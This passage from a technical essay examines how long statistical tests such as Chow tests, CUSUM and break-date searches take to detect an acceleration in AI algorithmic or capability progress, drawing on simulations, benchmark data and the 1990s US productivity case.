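Weatherhead and colleagues also studied shifts in level partway through a record, which can happen when a station replaces an instrument or a volcano erupts. A shift of unknown size halfway through the record makes the wait up to 1.59 times as long, even if its date is known. By the same arithmetic, a monitor who already allows for a jump at the break would need about 34 months instead of 21 to allow for another halfway through the wait. Ignoring the shift is worse because it biases the estimated trend.

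Separate evidence on the size of the shift reduces this increase in the standard error. For example, a station can run the old and new instruments side by side for a while. In one ten-year case with fairly persistent noise, a shift of unknown size made the standard error 1.8 times as large as it would be without a shift, but good separate evidence reduced this to 1.2 times. The arrival of reasoning models was a comparable shift in AI.

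The 21-month figure is a better starting point for AI, because a new kind of model could easily bring both a jump and a faster rate. The 13-month figure applies only if the monitor has good reason to rule out a jump.

### How noisy the data are

The main example assumes noise of one doubling. Real noise comes mainly from scatter in models' capability scores and errors in estimates of their training compute.

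Dividing scatter in capability by k, the value of extra compute, converts it to scatter in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168, so a scatter of 0.1 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale is 0.1/0.168, or 0.60, in natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.86 doublings.

The true scatter could be about 50% lower or higher than that, depending on which models the monitor uses. Ho and colleagues gave 0.05 as a typical value for the noise in their simulated data. The record-setting models on Epoch AI's index have a similar scatter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 apart on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, so one point on the index equals about 0.042 on that scale. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points per year and leaves a scatter of about 1.2 points,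 or 0.05 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale.

But those 13 models are a selected group, since each had to beat every earlier model to be included. Models from different developers vary more. xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 all came out between 8 and 24 July 2026. In Epoch AI's data, their scores range from 153.9 to 161.6, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, or 0.15 on the older scale. Some of this spread must come from differences in training compute, which a measure of efficiency would correct for. A scatter of 0.1 is a reasonable middle value.

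The scores themselves are also uncertain. For the newest record-setting models, the 90% intervals extend about 3 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than the 1.2 points of scatter around the line. Much of this error is presumably shared, because the index places every model relative to the same two anchors, so an error in the scale would move all the newest models up or down together. Such an error could change the line's slope without adding to the scatter around it.

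Compute is the larger problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades the organisation's estimates of training compute by confidence. The 90% intervals are a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" ones and 31 for "Speculative" ones. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 1, 2 and 3 doublings, so even "Confident" estimates have a typical error of a factor of two.

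Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Capability scatter of 0.86 doublings and a compute error of 1 doubling give

σ = √(0.86² + 1²) = 1.3 doublings

With noise of this size, the lag in the main example rises from 13 months to 16, or from 21 months to 25 if a jump is possible. Less certain compute estimates lengthen it further:

| Grade of compute estimate | Compute error, in doublings | Total σ, in doublings | Lag, in months | Lag if a jump is possible, in months |
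|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.0 | 1.3 | 16 | 25 |
| Likely | 2.0 | 2.2 | 23 | 36 |
| Speculative | 3.0 | 3.1 | 29 | 45 |

Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "Confident" when the developer reports the compute or gives enough detail to calculate it. The label is usually "Speculative" when Epoch AI has to rely on credible ranges for things such as training time and hardware, and it gives GPT-4 as an example. A monitor who has to rely on such estimates, with six models a year, could need two to four years to detect a doubling of the rate.

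Some compute estimates can't be used to test for an acceleration, however precise they look. When a developer reveals very little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. This method assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the others. If better algorithms had raised its scores, the method would attribute the improvement to extra compute and hide the acceleration. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude these estimates when they study the relationship between benchmarks and compute, which leaves fewer usable models.

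The uncertainty in k matters less here than it did for the rate. As k goes from 0.12 to 0.20, the range across the Llama families, the equivalent of a 0.1 capability scatter falls from 1.2 to 0.7 doublings. Adding a compute error of one doubling gives a total σ that falls from 1.6 to 1.2 doublings.

The 5% false alarm rate also depends on the noise being normally distributed, because the threshold of 1.645 standard errors comes from the normal distribution. When Ho and colleagues tested the residuals from their own data for normality, one standard test did not reject it, but three others did. With only six or seven models, a single unusual one can decide the result, so the true false alarm rate could differ from 5%.

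An acceleration would already have had large effects by 25 months after the break, when the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Algorithms would have improved about 80-fold (6.3 doublings) since the break, compared with about ninefold on the old trend. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the break would by then need only a little over 10^24.

### Capabilities are quicker to test than algorithms

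The same formula gives a much shorter wait for a monitor who asks only whether capabilities are improving faster. On Epoch AI's index, doubling the recent trend would add 14 points per year, and the scatter around the trend is about 1.2 points. With six models a year, the wait is a little over three months, or about five months if a jump is possible.

The difference has two causes. The monitor needs no compute estimates, which removes the largest source of noise. The change to be detected is also larger. With a k of 0.168, 14 points per year corresponds to about 5 doublings of effective compute, so doubling the whole trend adds about 5 doublings per year. Doubling algorithmic progress alone adds only 1.5 in the main example.

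These very short lags need some caution because a three-month verdict would rest on just two models and would depend heavily on the assumptions that the old trend is known exactly and that the noise is normally distributed.

A monitor could also look for faster algorithmic progress in the capability scores alone. An extra 1.5 doublings per year would add about 4 points per year to the index. A test could detect that in about eight months, or twelve if a jump is possible, but the monitor would have to know that training compute was still growing at its old pace.

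## Why live monitoring takes longer than the simplest case

Detecting a doubling of the rate takes 13 months, or 21 if a jump is possible, under assumptions that rarely hold in live monitoring. Dropping some of these assumptions adds a few months, but dropping others could add years.

### Searching for the date

The usual test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It fits one straight line to the whole record, then fits two separate lines, one on each side of the date, and measures how much better the two lines fit:

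F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two lines. n is the number of models, m is the number of parameters in the two lines (four, since each has a level and a slope), and k is the number of parameters the second line adds (two). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test detects a break only when F is larger than it would usually be by chance.

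The Chow test has to estimate the old trend, which the main example took as known. If the record covers T₀ years before the break and T years after it, the variance of the difference between the two slopes is

12σ²/r × (1/T₀³ + 1/T³)

With three years of data before the break, the 21-month lag becomes 23 months, and with two years it becomes 31. With 21 months or less, no wait is long enough, because the old slope stays too uncertain however precisely the new one is measured. This constraint applies to AI because Epoch AI dates the last change of pace in its capability index to April 2024, so the current trend is less than three years old.

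A monitor who doesn't know the date can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F. But the largest of many chance results is bigger than a typical one, so the usual critical value would produce too many false alarms. The standard remedy is to compare the largest F with a higher critical value that allows for the search. The econometrician Donald Andrews published this remedy in 1993, and Hansen (2012) explains it in *Structural Breaks*.

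When only one parameter can change and the false alarm rate is 1%, the critical value rises from 6.6 to 12.2. The estimated change therefore has to be 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.6 (the square roots of the critical values). With a power of 80%, this lengthens the lag in the main example from about 17 months to 19, or from 26 to 31 if a jump is possible. These figures are only a rough guide, because Andrews's theory does not strictly cover data with a time trend.

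The search also works worst for recent dates, which matter most to a live monitor. Dates near either end of the record leave too few points to fit one of the lines, so the usual rule excludes the first and last 15%. If models come out steadily and the record starts three years before the break, the true date becomes eligible about six months after the break. If the record starts eight years before, it takes 17 months. A monitor can relax the rule, but a line fitted to two or three models is very unreliable.

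Small samples also make tests for a break less reliable. Hansen searched for a break in a model of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The result was significant by Andrews's critical values (p = 0.008), but when Hansen simulated the test on artificial data without a break, the p-value rose to 0.106. That sample had about 200 quarters, many times the number of frontier models available.

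A long record may also contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding them in 1998. An analyst can search for all the break dates at once, or find one, split the record there and search each part again. Every split leaves less data for judging the most recent change.

### One search with two answers

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, looked for a break in AI models' "research taste", meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Their benchmark tests the last two skills. The model under test directs experiments on eight AI research problems while another AI system writes the code, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Human experts attempted the same problems under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem is the baseline.

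The models were scored in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computation the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final scores, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert's solution gets 1.

For the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at each release date with at least three models on either side. The largest F statistic was 26.5, for a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They then generated 3,000 series with no break by resampling the models' distances from a single straight line, and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these series produced an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7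 to 5.0).

For the performance multiplier, the largest F was 7.2, and 12% of the series without a break reached an F at least that large (p = 0.12). Jaffe and Sherburn therefore fitted a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

The two measures can disagree because the last improvements in score take the most computation. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose about 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score long before the model's time ran out. A trend can therefore appear to bend in one measure but not the other. The second result is also weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, because the fit used only 17 models, too few to detect a moderate break reliably, and the largest F statistic fell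 on the same date in both measures.

The change was so large that not knowing its date mattered little for the compute multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the problems and attempts, the search chose 11 December in only 48% of cases and usually picked a nearby release in the rest. Fixing the date would have narrowed the interval for the new doubling time only to 2.3–4.8 months. However, the break is in how well models direct research. Better research taste could speed up algorithmic progress, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it has.

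### Testing at every release

A live monitor will naturally test again whenever a new model comes out, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a monitor suspects that progress accelerated on a particular date and runs the 5% test from the main example after each of the next 12 releases, over two years. The chance of at least one false alarm is then more than a quarter. To bring it back to 5%, the monitor has to raise the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to about 2.5, which lengthens the lag from 13 months to about 16.

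Factories have the same problem when they inspect a production line continuously. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, now known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM. For AI, the monitor could update the total S after each model:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − 0.5)

Here x is the model's lead over the old trend in doublings, with noise of one doubling as before. While the old trend continues, x averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 keeps pulling the total S back down. After an acceleration, the leads grow and S climbs. The monitor reports an acceleration when S reaches a threshold h. This method doesn't require an estimate of when the break occurred.

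The table shows the effect of raising h, using the main example's figures. The false alarm times come from a standard approximation, and the lags assume that S starts at zero and that the noise after the break cancels out.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 years | 11 months |
| 3 | 20 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 56 years | 15 months |
| 5 | 156 years | 17 months |

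Each step up in the threshold delays detection by two months and makes false alarms about three times rarer, but this depends on knowing the old trend. If the old rate was 1.8 doublings per year instead of the assumed 1.5, the models would gradually pull ahead of the assumed trend without any acceleration, and a monitor with a threshold of 3 would raise a false alarm after about three and a half years even without noise. Published estimates of the rate differ by far more than 0.3 doublings per year. A lasting jump of one doubling would set off the same alarm in about a year.

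Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White adapted sequential monitoring to economic data in 1996. In their method, the analyst estimates the old relationship from a fixed stretch of history and then tests each new observation against a boundary that widens over time. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts. But an acceleration that begins years after monitoring started takes longer to detect, because it has to cross a wider boundary.

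### A trend that wanders

All these calculations treat the noise as specific to each model, so it averages out as more models appear. But progress itself may be uneven, since one year may bring a major invention and the next may not. Later models build on earlier discoveries, so a good year improves all of them.

The simplest description is a random walk. Each year's progress equals the average rate plus a random shock with a standard deviation of ω doublings, and the shocks accumulate. After T years, the shocks have moved the trend by a typical amount of ω√T. The best estimate of the rise in the rate, δ, is the lead over the old trend divided by T, so its standard error is ω/√T. Setting δ equal to z = 2.49 standard errors, as in the basic formula, gives

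T = z²ω²/δ²

With ω = 1 and δ = 1.5, the lag is about 2.7 years, even if the monitor measures every model perfectly. Adding more models doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the same lucky or unlucky years. The lag falls to eight months if ω is 0.5 and rises to 11 years if ω is 2. A larger acceleration shortens the lag more than it did before. If the rate quadruples instead of doubling, δ triples and the lag falls to a ninth, or less than four months.

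Nobody has a good estimate of ω for AI, but a value of 1 is plausible. If jumps as large as the one from early reasoning models (3.3 doublings) came at random about once a decade, they alone would give ω² = 0.1 × 3.3² ≈ 1.1, or ω of about 1.

A monitor who ignores the wandering will get false alarms as well as a misleadingly short lag. With ω = 1, the 13-month test in the main example would report an acceleration about 20% of the time even if the average rate had not changed. *TasteVal* has the same problem because it resamples models' distances from the line one by one, which breaks up any runs of good or bad luck. Jaffe and Sherburn did find such runs, with models above the single line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle. Their p-value is strong evidence against a straight line with independent scatter, but weaker evidence against a trend that wanders.

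The average rate of progress might also drift. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* finds that a non-negligible part of each quarter's change in productivity growth is permanent. If AI progress behaves the same way, small accelerations and slowdowns happen all the time. Anyone monitoring progress would then have to ask how large a change matters instead of whether one has occurred.

### Models that appear late or never

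Outside monitors usually see a model only when its developer releases it, after training and testing. If a company's algorithms start improving faster in January but the first models to benefit come out in July, public data stay on the old trend for six months, and a 13-month detection lag becomes 19 months. Better statistical methods can't remove this delay. *TasteVal*'s results include the delay because it dates each model from when the developer made it generally available, so the work behind its December 2025 break must have happened earlier.

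A changing release delay is worse than a constant one because it alters the measured rate of progress. If a developer shortens its delay by three months over a year, that year's releases contain 15 months of progress, and the measured rate rises by a quarter. If the delay grows by three months, the year's releases contain only nine months of progress. A company that adds safety tests because its models are improving faster could therefore hide part of the acceleration.

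Some models are never released, so they never enter the public record. If a developer keeps its best systems for its own research, public progress could even slow down while internal progress speeds up. The scenario Forethought analyses begins this way, with a company deploying AI internally to automate all its AI research. A monitor who relies on public releases would see no effect until the company released models produced by this research.

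### The US productivity acceleration

Economists have faced the same problem with labour productivity, the output of an economy per hour of work. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), describe how US productivity growth averaged close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, fell to 1.5% until 1995, then returned to about 3%. The rate roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, as in the main example, but quarterly growth was so noisy that in 43% of quarters since 1947 the annualised rate was above 5% or below zero.

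The acceleration in US productivity growth did not show up in the official figures at first. According to *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005), the US president's economic advisers projected growth of 1.2% a year in their 1996 report, consistent with the figures published in 1995 and 1996. Later revisions showed that growth had begun to rise before 1995. There had been signs of faster growth in reports from individual companies but not in the national figures. Many economists attributed the improvement to the business cycle, and doubts persisted for about five years, until the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing strongly instead of falling back.

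The random-walk formula predicts a lag of about that length. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) reports that annualised quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points from 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 points after that. If the quarters are independent, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation, so ω is between 1.25 and 1.5 points per year. For a rise of 1.5 points, the formula gives a lag of about four to six years.

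Their own results are consistent with this. They fitted a model in which the economy switches between high and low growth and calculated the probability of being in the high-growth state. Using only data on productivity and hours of work up to mid-2002, they got a probability of about 0.5, so after six years these data still could not show which state the economy was in.

Kahn and Rich shortened the wait by adding two series, workers' pay and consumption, both measured relative to hours worked. Economic theory predicts that these follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but their short-term noise is partly different. With all the series, the probability of high growth was 0.69 using data to the end of 1998, above 0.9 with one more quarter of data, and above 0.95 using data to the end of 1999. Their model dates the change to 1997 or early 1998, depending on the threshold, so the evidence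 became strong within about two years.

That first exercise used revised figures, which nobody had at the time. In 2006, Kahn and Rich repeated it with the data as published in each year and got a similar result, with a preliminary sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. When they added stock prices, which react quickly to news, the estimates became more erratic.

The faster method also gave more false alarms. Kahn and Rich report that the model's estimated probability of a return to high growth reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but the estimates made with hindsight were 0.10 or less each time. In 2005 the model began to signal a slowdown, but the signal disappeared when the government revised its pay figures upwards.

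People tracking AI progress have some advantages over these economists, since nobody revises release dates and there is no business cycle to filter out. But the economists had half a century of quarterly data, which included both a fast and a slow period, and they knew from theory which other series should share the trend. Missing such a change can do harm. Kahn and Rich note the widespread belief that policymakers failed to recognise the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s, set interest rates too low and so contributed to double-digit inflation.

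### Progress made before detection

If progress doubles in speed, a 13-month detection lag covers 26 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The total is similar for a 1.5-fold or fourfold acceleration, at two to three years' worth before the test has an 80% chance of detecting the change, if models' noise is independent. If the monitor also has to allow for a jump, the total rises to roughly three and a half to four years' worth.

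Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from compute and software in a year at recent rates. The analysis attributes half of recent progress to compute and then holds compute fixed, so three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress.

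If the old rate is 1.5 doublings per year, six years of algorithmic progress in one year is 9 doublings. The basic formula gives a lag of between four and five months, or about seven if a jump is possible. In seven months, algorithms would make three and a half years of progress at the old rate. With a six-month release delay added, the year would be over before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration. For ten years of overall progress in one year, the formula gives less than two months, by which time perhaps one new model would have come out. At such speeds, the wait depends mostly on when outsiders can see the models.

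A gradual acceleration takes longer to detect because the test depends on how far efficiency has risen above the old trend, and that lead builds up more slowly. If the rate climbs steadily from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year over two years instead of doubling at once, the lag in the main example grows from 13 months to about 25. In both cases, efficiency is about 1.6 or 1.7 doublings above the old trend by then. A gradual acceleration also has no single break date to find. And if the monitor keeps re-estimating the old trend from recent models, the baseline will include part of the acceleration.

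A gradual start could give more warning of a self-reinforcing acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled every year, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration after about 19 months. By then the rate would be three times the original, and nearly three years' worth of progress at the original rate would have happened. If the acceleration continued, the next 12 months would bring more than four years' worth. A monitor who saw each model promptly would get the result before most of that progress, but with a six-month release delay, nearly two years' worth would happen before the monitor got the result.

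## Tests on simulated benchmark data

The calculations above treat each complication separately. With simulated data, researchers can test the whole method at once, including the step that turns benchmark scores into a trend, and they know whether and when the simulated progress accelerated. Ho and colleagues ran such a test in the *Rosetta Stone* paper to estimate how much data a monitor needs to detect a doubling in the speed at which capabilities improve.

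### From benchmark scores to a capability index

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Models score near 0% while it is too hard for them and near 100% once it is too easy. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models are likely to reach the top score quickly, as Epoch AI notes in its description of the public index built on this method.

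On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a gain of 0.55 units, about a year of progress among the leading models, raises the score from 30% to 70% if it is centred on the benchmark's difficulty. The same gain raises a model that already scores 88% only to 97%, so anyone looking at raw scores would think that progress had slowed. They could also mistakenly see an acceleration when several benchmarks reach their ceilings in quick succession just because they were about equally hard.

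Researchers observe only the scores, so they have to estimate C, D and α together. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

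The method works with sparse data. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, though each model needed scores on at least four benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't build in any assumption about how fast capabilities grow.

### The simulated acceleration

In the example settings, 600 models come out at random times between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises by 0.35 units per year until the start of 2027 and several times as fast after that. Each model's capability varies randomly around this trend, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 30 benchmarks get harder by a constant 0.35 units per year. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

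Using only the scores, the detection procedure estimates the capabilities, fits a line with one bend to the trend among frontier models, and chooses the date of the bend that fits best. It then divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and reports an acceleration if this slope ratio is above a threshold. Ho and colleagues name 2 as the threshold.

The simulations covered accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, noise from half to four times the baseline, and cases in which all or only a quarter of the models accelerated. The table compares the results with the basic formula from the simplest case, which assumes a known break date and a false alarm rate of 5%.

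| Case | Simulation | Basic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold acceleration, baseline noise | 2–3 months | 2.2 months |
| Noise rises from half to four times baseline | 4.1 times as long | 4 times as long |
| All models accelerate instead of a quarter | 27% faster | 37% faster |
| Acceleration is fourfold instead of twofold | Slightly faster | 52% faster |
| No acceleration | 38% false alarms on average (14–54%) | 5% false alarms |

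Some details of the experiment are unclear. The main text puts the smaller share of accelerating models at 25%, but the appendix puts it at 10%. The appendix also lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times instead of 2, 4 and 8. The printed formula for capability has a noise term before the break but none after it. This is probably a typo, but if the code also left out the noise, the lags would be too short. The results are better evidence of which factors matter most than of exact waiting times.

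### Why the lag is so short

With 60 models per year, noise of 0.05 and a rise in the slope of 0.35 units per year, the basic formula gives

T = (3 × 2.49² × 0.05² / (60 × 0.35²))^(1/3) = 0.18 years

or about 2.2 months. The agreement with the simulation is a little lucky, because the procedure concentrates on frontier models. If that means models that beat every earlier one, only about ten of the 60 would qualify each year. But these record-setters would also be closer to their own trend, with a scatter of about 0.03, and the formula would still give just under three months.

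A real monitor has fewer frontier models and probably noisier ones. With six per year and noise of 0.1, the formula gives between seven and eight months, or about a year if a jump is possible. (The three months given earlier for Epoch AI's index assumed the recent trend, which is steeper than 0.35 units per year, and half as much noise.)

The old trend can also be estimated precisely in the simulation, since about 420 models come out before the break. Each model's scores are available immediately. As described, the simulation adds noise to capabilities and difficulties but not to the scores themselves, so all of a model's scores imply the same capability. Real models are less consistent. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula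 explained 71% of the variation on average. A new model's estimated capability therefore depends partly on which benchmarks people have run so far, and the simulation leaves out that source of noise.

### Why the size of the acceleration mattered so little

According to the formula, the lag should fall from 2.2 months for a twofold acceleration to 1.1 months for a fourfold one and 0.6 months for an eightfold one. In the simulation, the lag depended little on the size of the acceleration. The paper doesn't explain why, and it is inconsistent about the eightfold case. It says in one place that larger accelerations took slightly less time to detect, and in another that only the fourfold one did.

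One likely reason is that the lags are already close to the shortest possible. Only three models come out in 0.6 months and five in 1.1 months, which is too few to fit a new slope and find the date of the bend. If the procedure needs, say, eight models after the bend, every large acceleration will take at least six weeks to detect.

The fixed threshold may also make small accelerations look easier to detect than they are. If the rate has exactly doubled and the threshold is a ratio of 2, the estimated ratio will be above the threshold only about half the time, no matter how much data the monitor collects. But in the first weeks, the estimate is so noisy that it can easily cross the threshold by chance. If the reported lag is the time until the first crossing, some of the quick detections of a twofold acceleration are due to this noise.

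Benchmark saturation is a weaker explanation because the reported detections came before a typical model would have reached the difficulty that benchmarks have in 2030. That would take nearly seven months after an eightfold acceleration. Models would eventually outgrow even the hardest simulated benchmarks, and the index could no longer measure them well.

The experiment also assumes that progress speeds up all at once. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Ho and colleagues point out that a real acceleration might be more continuous and need other methods to detect.

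### A test of capabilities, not of algorithms

The simulation does not include training compute, so the test would detect an acceleration whether a company improved its algorithms faster or bought chips faster.

The procedure could also miss an acceleration in algorithmic progress entirely. With the *Rosetta Stone* paper's average value for extra compute (k = 0.168), 0.35 units per year equals about 3 doublings of effective compute per year. Suppose half of that comes from compute and half from algorithms. If algorithmic progress rises from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year while compute growth stays the same, the total rises from 3 to 4.5. The slope ratio is then 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2, and more data would only bring the estimate closer to 1.5. A statistical test for any increase in the slope could detect this change, but it would need about 12 months with six models per year and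 noise of 0.1.

### What an alarm is worth

On average, the procedure found an acceleration in 38% of the simulated records that had none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

The likely cause is that the procedure chooses the date of the bend. It can place the bend a few weeks before the end of the record, where a few good models are enough to double the slope. If the date were fixed and there were no acceleration, the slope would be at least twice the old one about 23% of the time over a single month, but almost never over three months.

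The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common accelerations are. Suppose 10% of periods contain one and the test detects 90% of them, a rate assumed here because the paper doesn't report the test's power. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an acceleration and the test detects 90 of them. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms. About one in five alarms (90 of 432) is therefore real.

The next table gives the share of alarms that are real for other assumptions, still with a power of 90%.

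| False alarm rate | 10% prior chance | 30% prior chance | 50% prior chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| 14% | 42% | 73% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% | 63% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative here than an alarm. Only 10 of the 568 periods without an alarm contain an acceleration, so the probability of an acceleration falls from 10% to under 2%. This assumes the test has 90% power, but a threshold of 2 would not give it that much power to detect a true doubling.

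Ho and colleagues say the procedure is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate, but should not be treated as definitive on its own. They are less careful in their website summary, where they write that they can "reliably detect" a twofold speedup within two to three months and don't mention the false alarms.

If a second test with independent errors, a 5% false alarm rate and the same power as the first also indicated an acceleration, the chance that the acceleration was real would rise from 21% to 83%. Running the same procedure again a month later would raise this chance much less, because most of the data would be the same.

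The false alarm rate matters even more if an alarm has legal or commercial consequences. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common threshold for automated AI research based on the observed rate of progress. Evaluators would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and determine whether a new model breaks it. If a company had to slow down or add safeguards whenever a model broke the trend, a rule that raised false alarms in 38% of quiet periods would be hard to defend.

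The paper describes its detection method as "ad hoc" and suggests borrowing better ones from research on time series and sequential testing, such as the CUSUM. The basic formula suggests that the added delay could be small. With the simulation's settings and a false alarm rate of 1%, the lag rises from 2.2 months to a little over three if the monitor searches for the break date and uses a critical value that allows for the search. Repeated testing would add to that. So most of the false alarms come from the decision rule and not from a lack of data, at least in a simulation with 60 models per year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) replaces the slope ratio with a comparison of how well different curves predict later data, though it presents this as an approximate technique and not a formal test.

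### Other simulations

Few other simulations address the question. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tested a detector on artificial series with exponential, levelling-off and "jolting" growth. The detector found 95%, 92% and 85% of the jolts at low, medium and high noise, with false alarm rates of 5%, 8% and 15%. These detection rates look much better than 38%, but the paper reports no detection lag, so they can't show how soon a live monitor would detect a jolt. Orban also defines a jolt by a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that the acceleration is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth also meets that condition, although it is steady progress on a logarithmic plot.

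*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for studying algorithmic progress. It models software progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random times, each of which improves the software by the same percentage. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate in one version of the model, while in the other, better software speeds up research, so each idea makes the next one come sooner. An observer sees every idea arrive and has to decide which version is true, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

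For small accelerations, the number of ideas the observer needs is about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each idea. The two-thirds power has the same origin as in the basic formula.

Li and colleagues then set the initial doubling time to 4.5 months, assumed that each doubling of software quality raises the arrival rate by about 31%, and calculated the waits for ideas of different sizes. The last column shows the average time left before progress in the model becomes infinite, at which point its equations no longer describe anything real.

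| Improvement per idea | Ideas needed | Average wait, in months | Arrival rate by then, relative to the start | Average time left, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 90 times | 0.3 |

The observer can detect the acceleration while most of the time is still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but only when little time is left if it consists of a few large ones. Better benchmarks would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the random timing of the ideas, much as it comes from random yearly changes when the trend itself drifts.

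Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations and not forecasts. They designed the experiment to favour the observer, who knows the original rate and the exact strength of the feedback and decides only once. The acceleration also starts at the beginning of the record. An observer who didn't know the original rate would probably need about 1.59 times as many ideas, the same factor as for a possible jump in the basic formula, but Li and colleagues have not proved this.

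## The acceleration of 2024 and how long it took to recognise

AI capabilities began to improve faster at some point in 2024, at least on most public measures. Unlike with a simulated acceleration, monitors had to detect this one from late releases, a handful of leading models and benchmarks that were still changing, so it shows how long recognition takes in practice. It is a test of detecting faster progress in capabilities, which may or may not have come from better algorithms.

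### From the first hint to a firm finding

Analysts now usually date the acceleration to April 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September that year. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues published the first hint of an acceleration in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon. They found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024".

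In November 2025, Ho and colleagues ran the detection procedure from their simulations on real benchmark scores. It put the break in April 2024 and gave a slope ratio of 1.95, below their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. They reported it anyway, and noted that METR's doubling time had perhaps fallen by a similar ratio, from seven months to four.

Epoch AI followed in December with an analysis of 149 models, 17 of which had set a record on its index. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. The Bayes factor was 5.7, which means the data were 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one. That would raise a prior probability of acceleration from 10% to 39%, or from 50% to 85%. Even 20 months after the estimated break, the 90% interval for the ratio of the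 later slope to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

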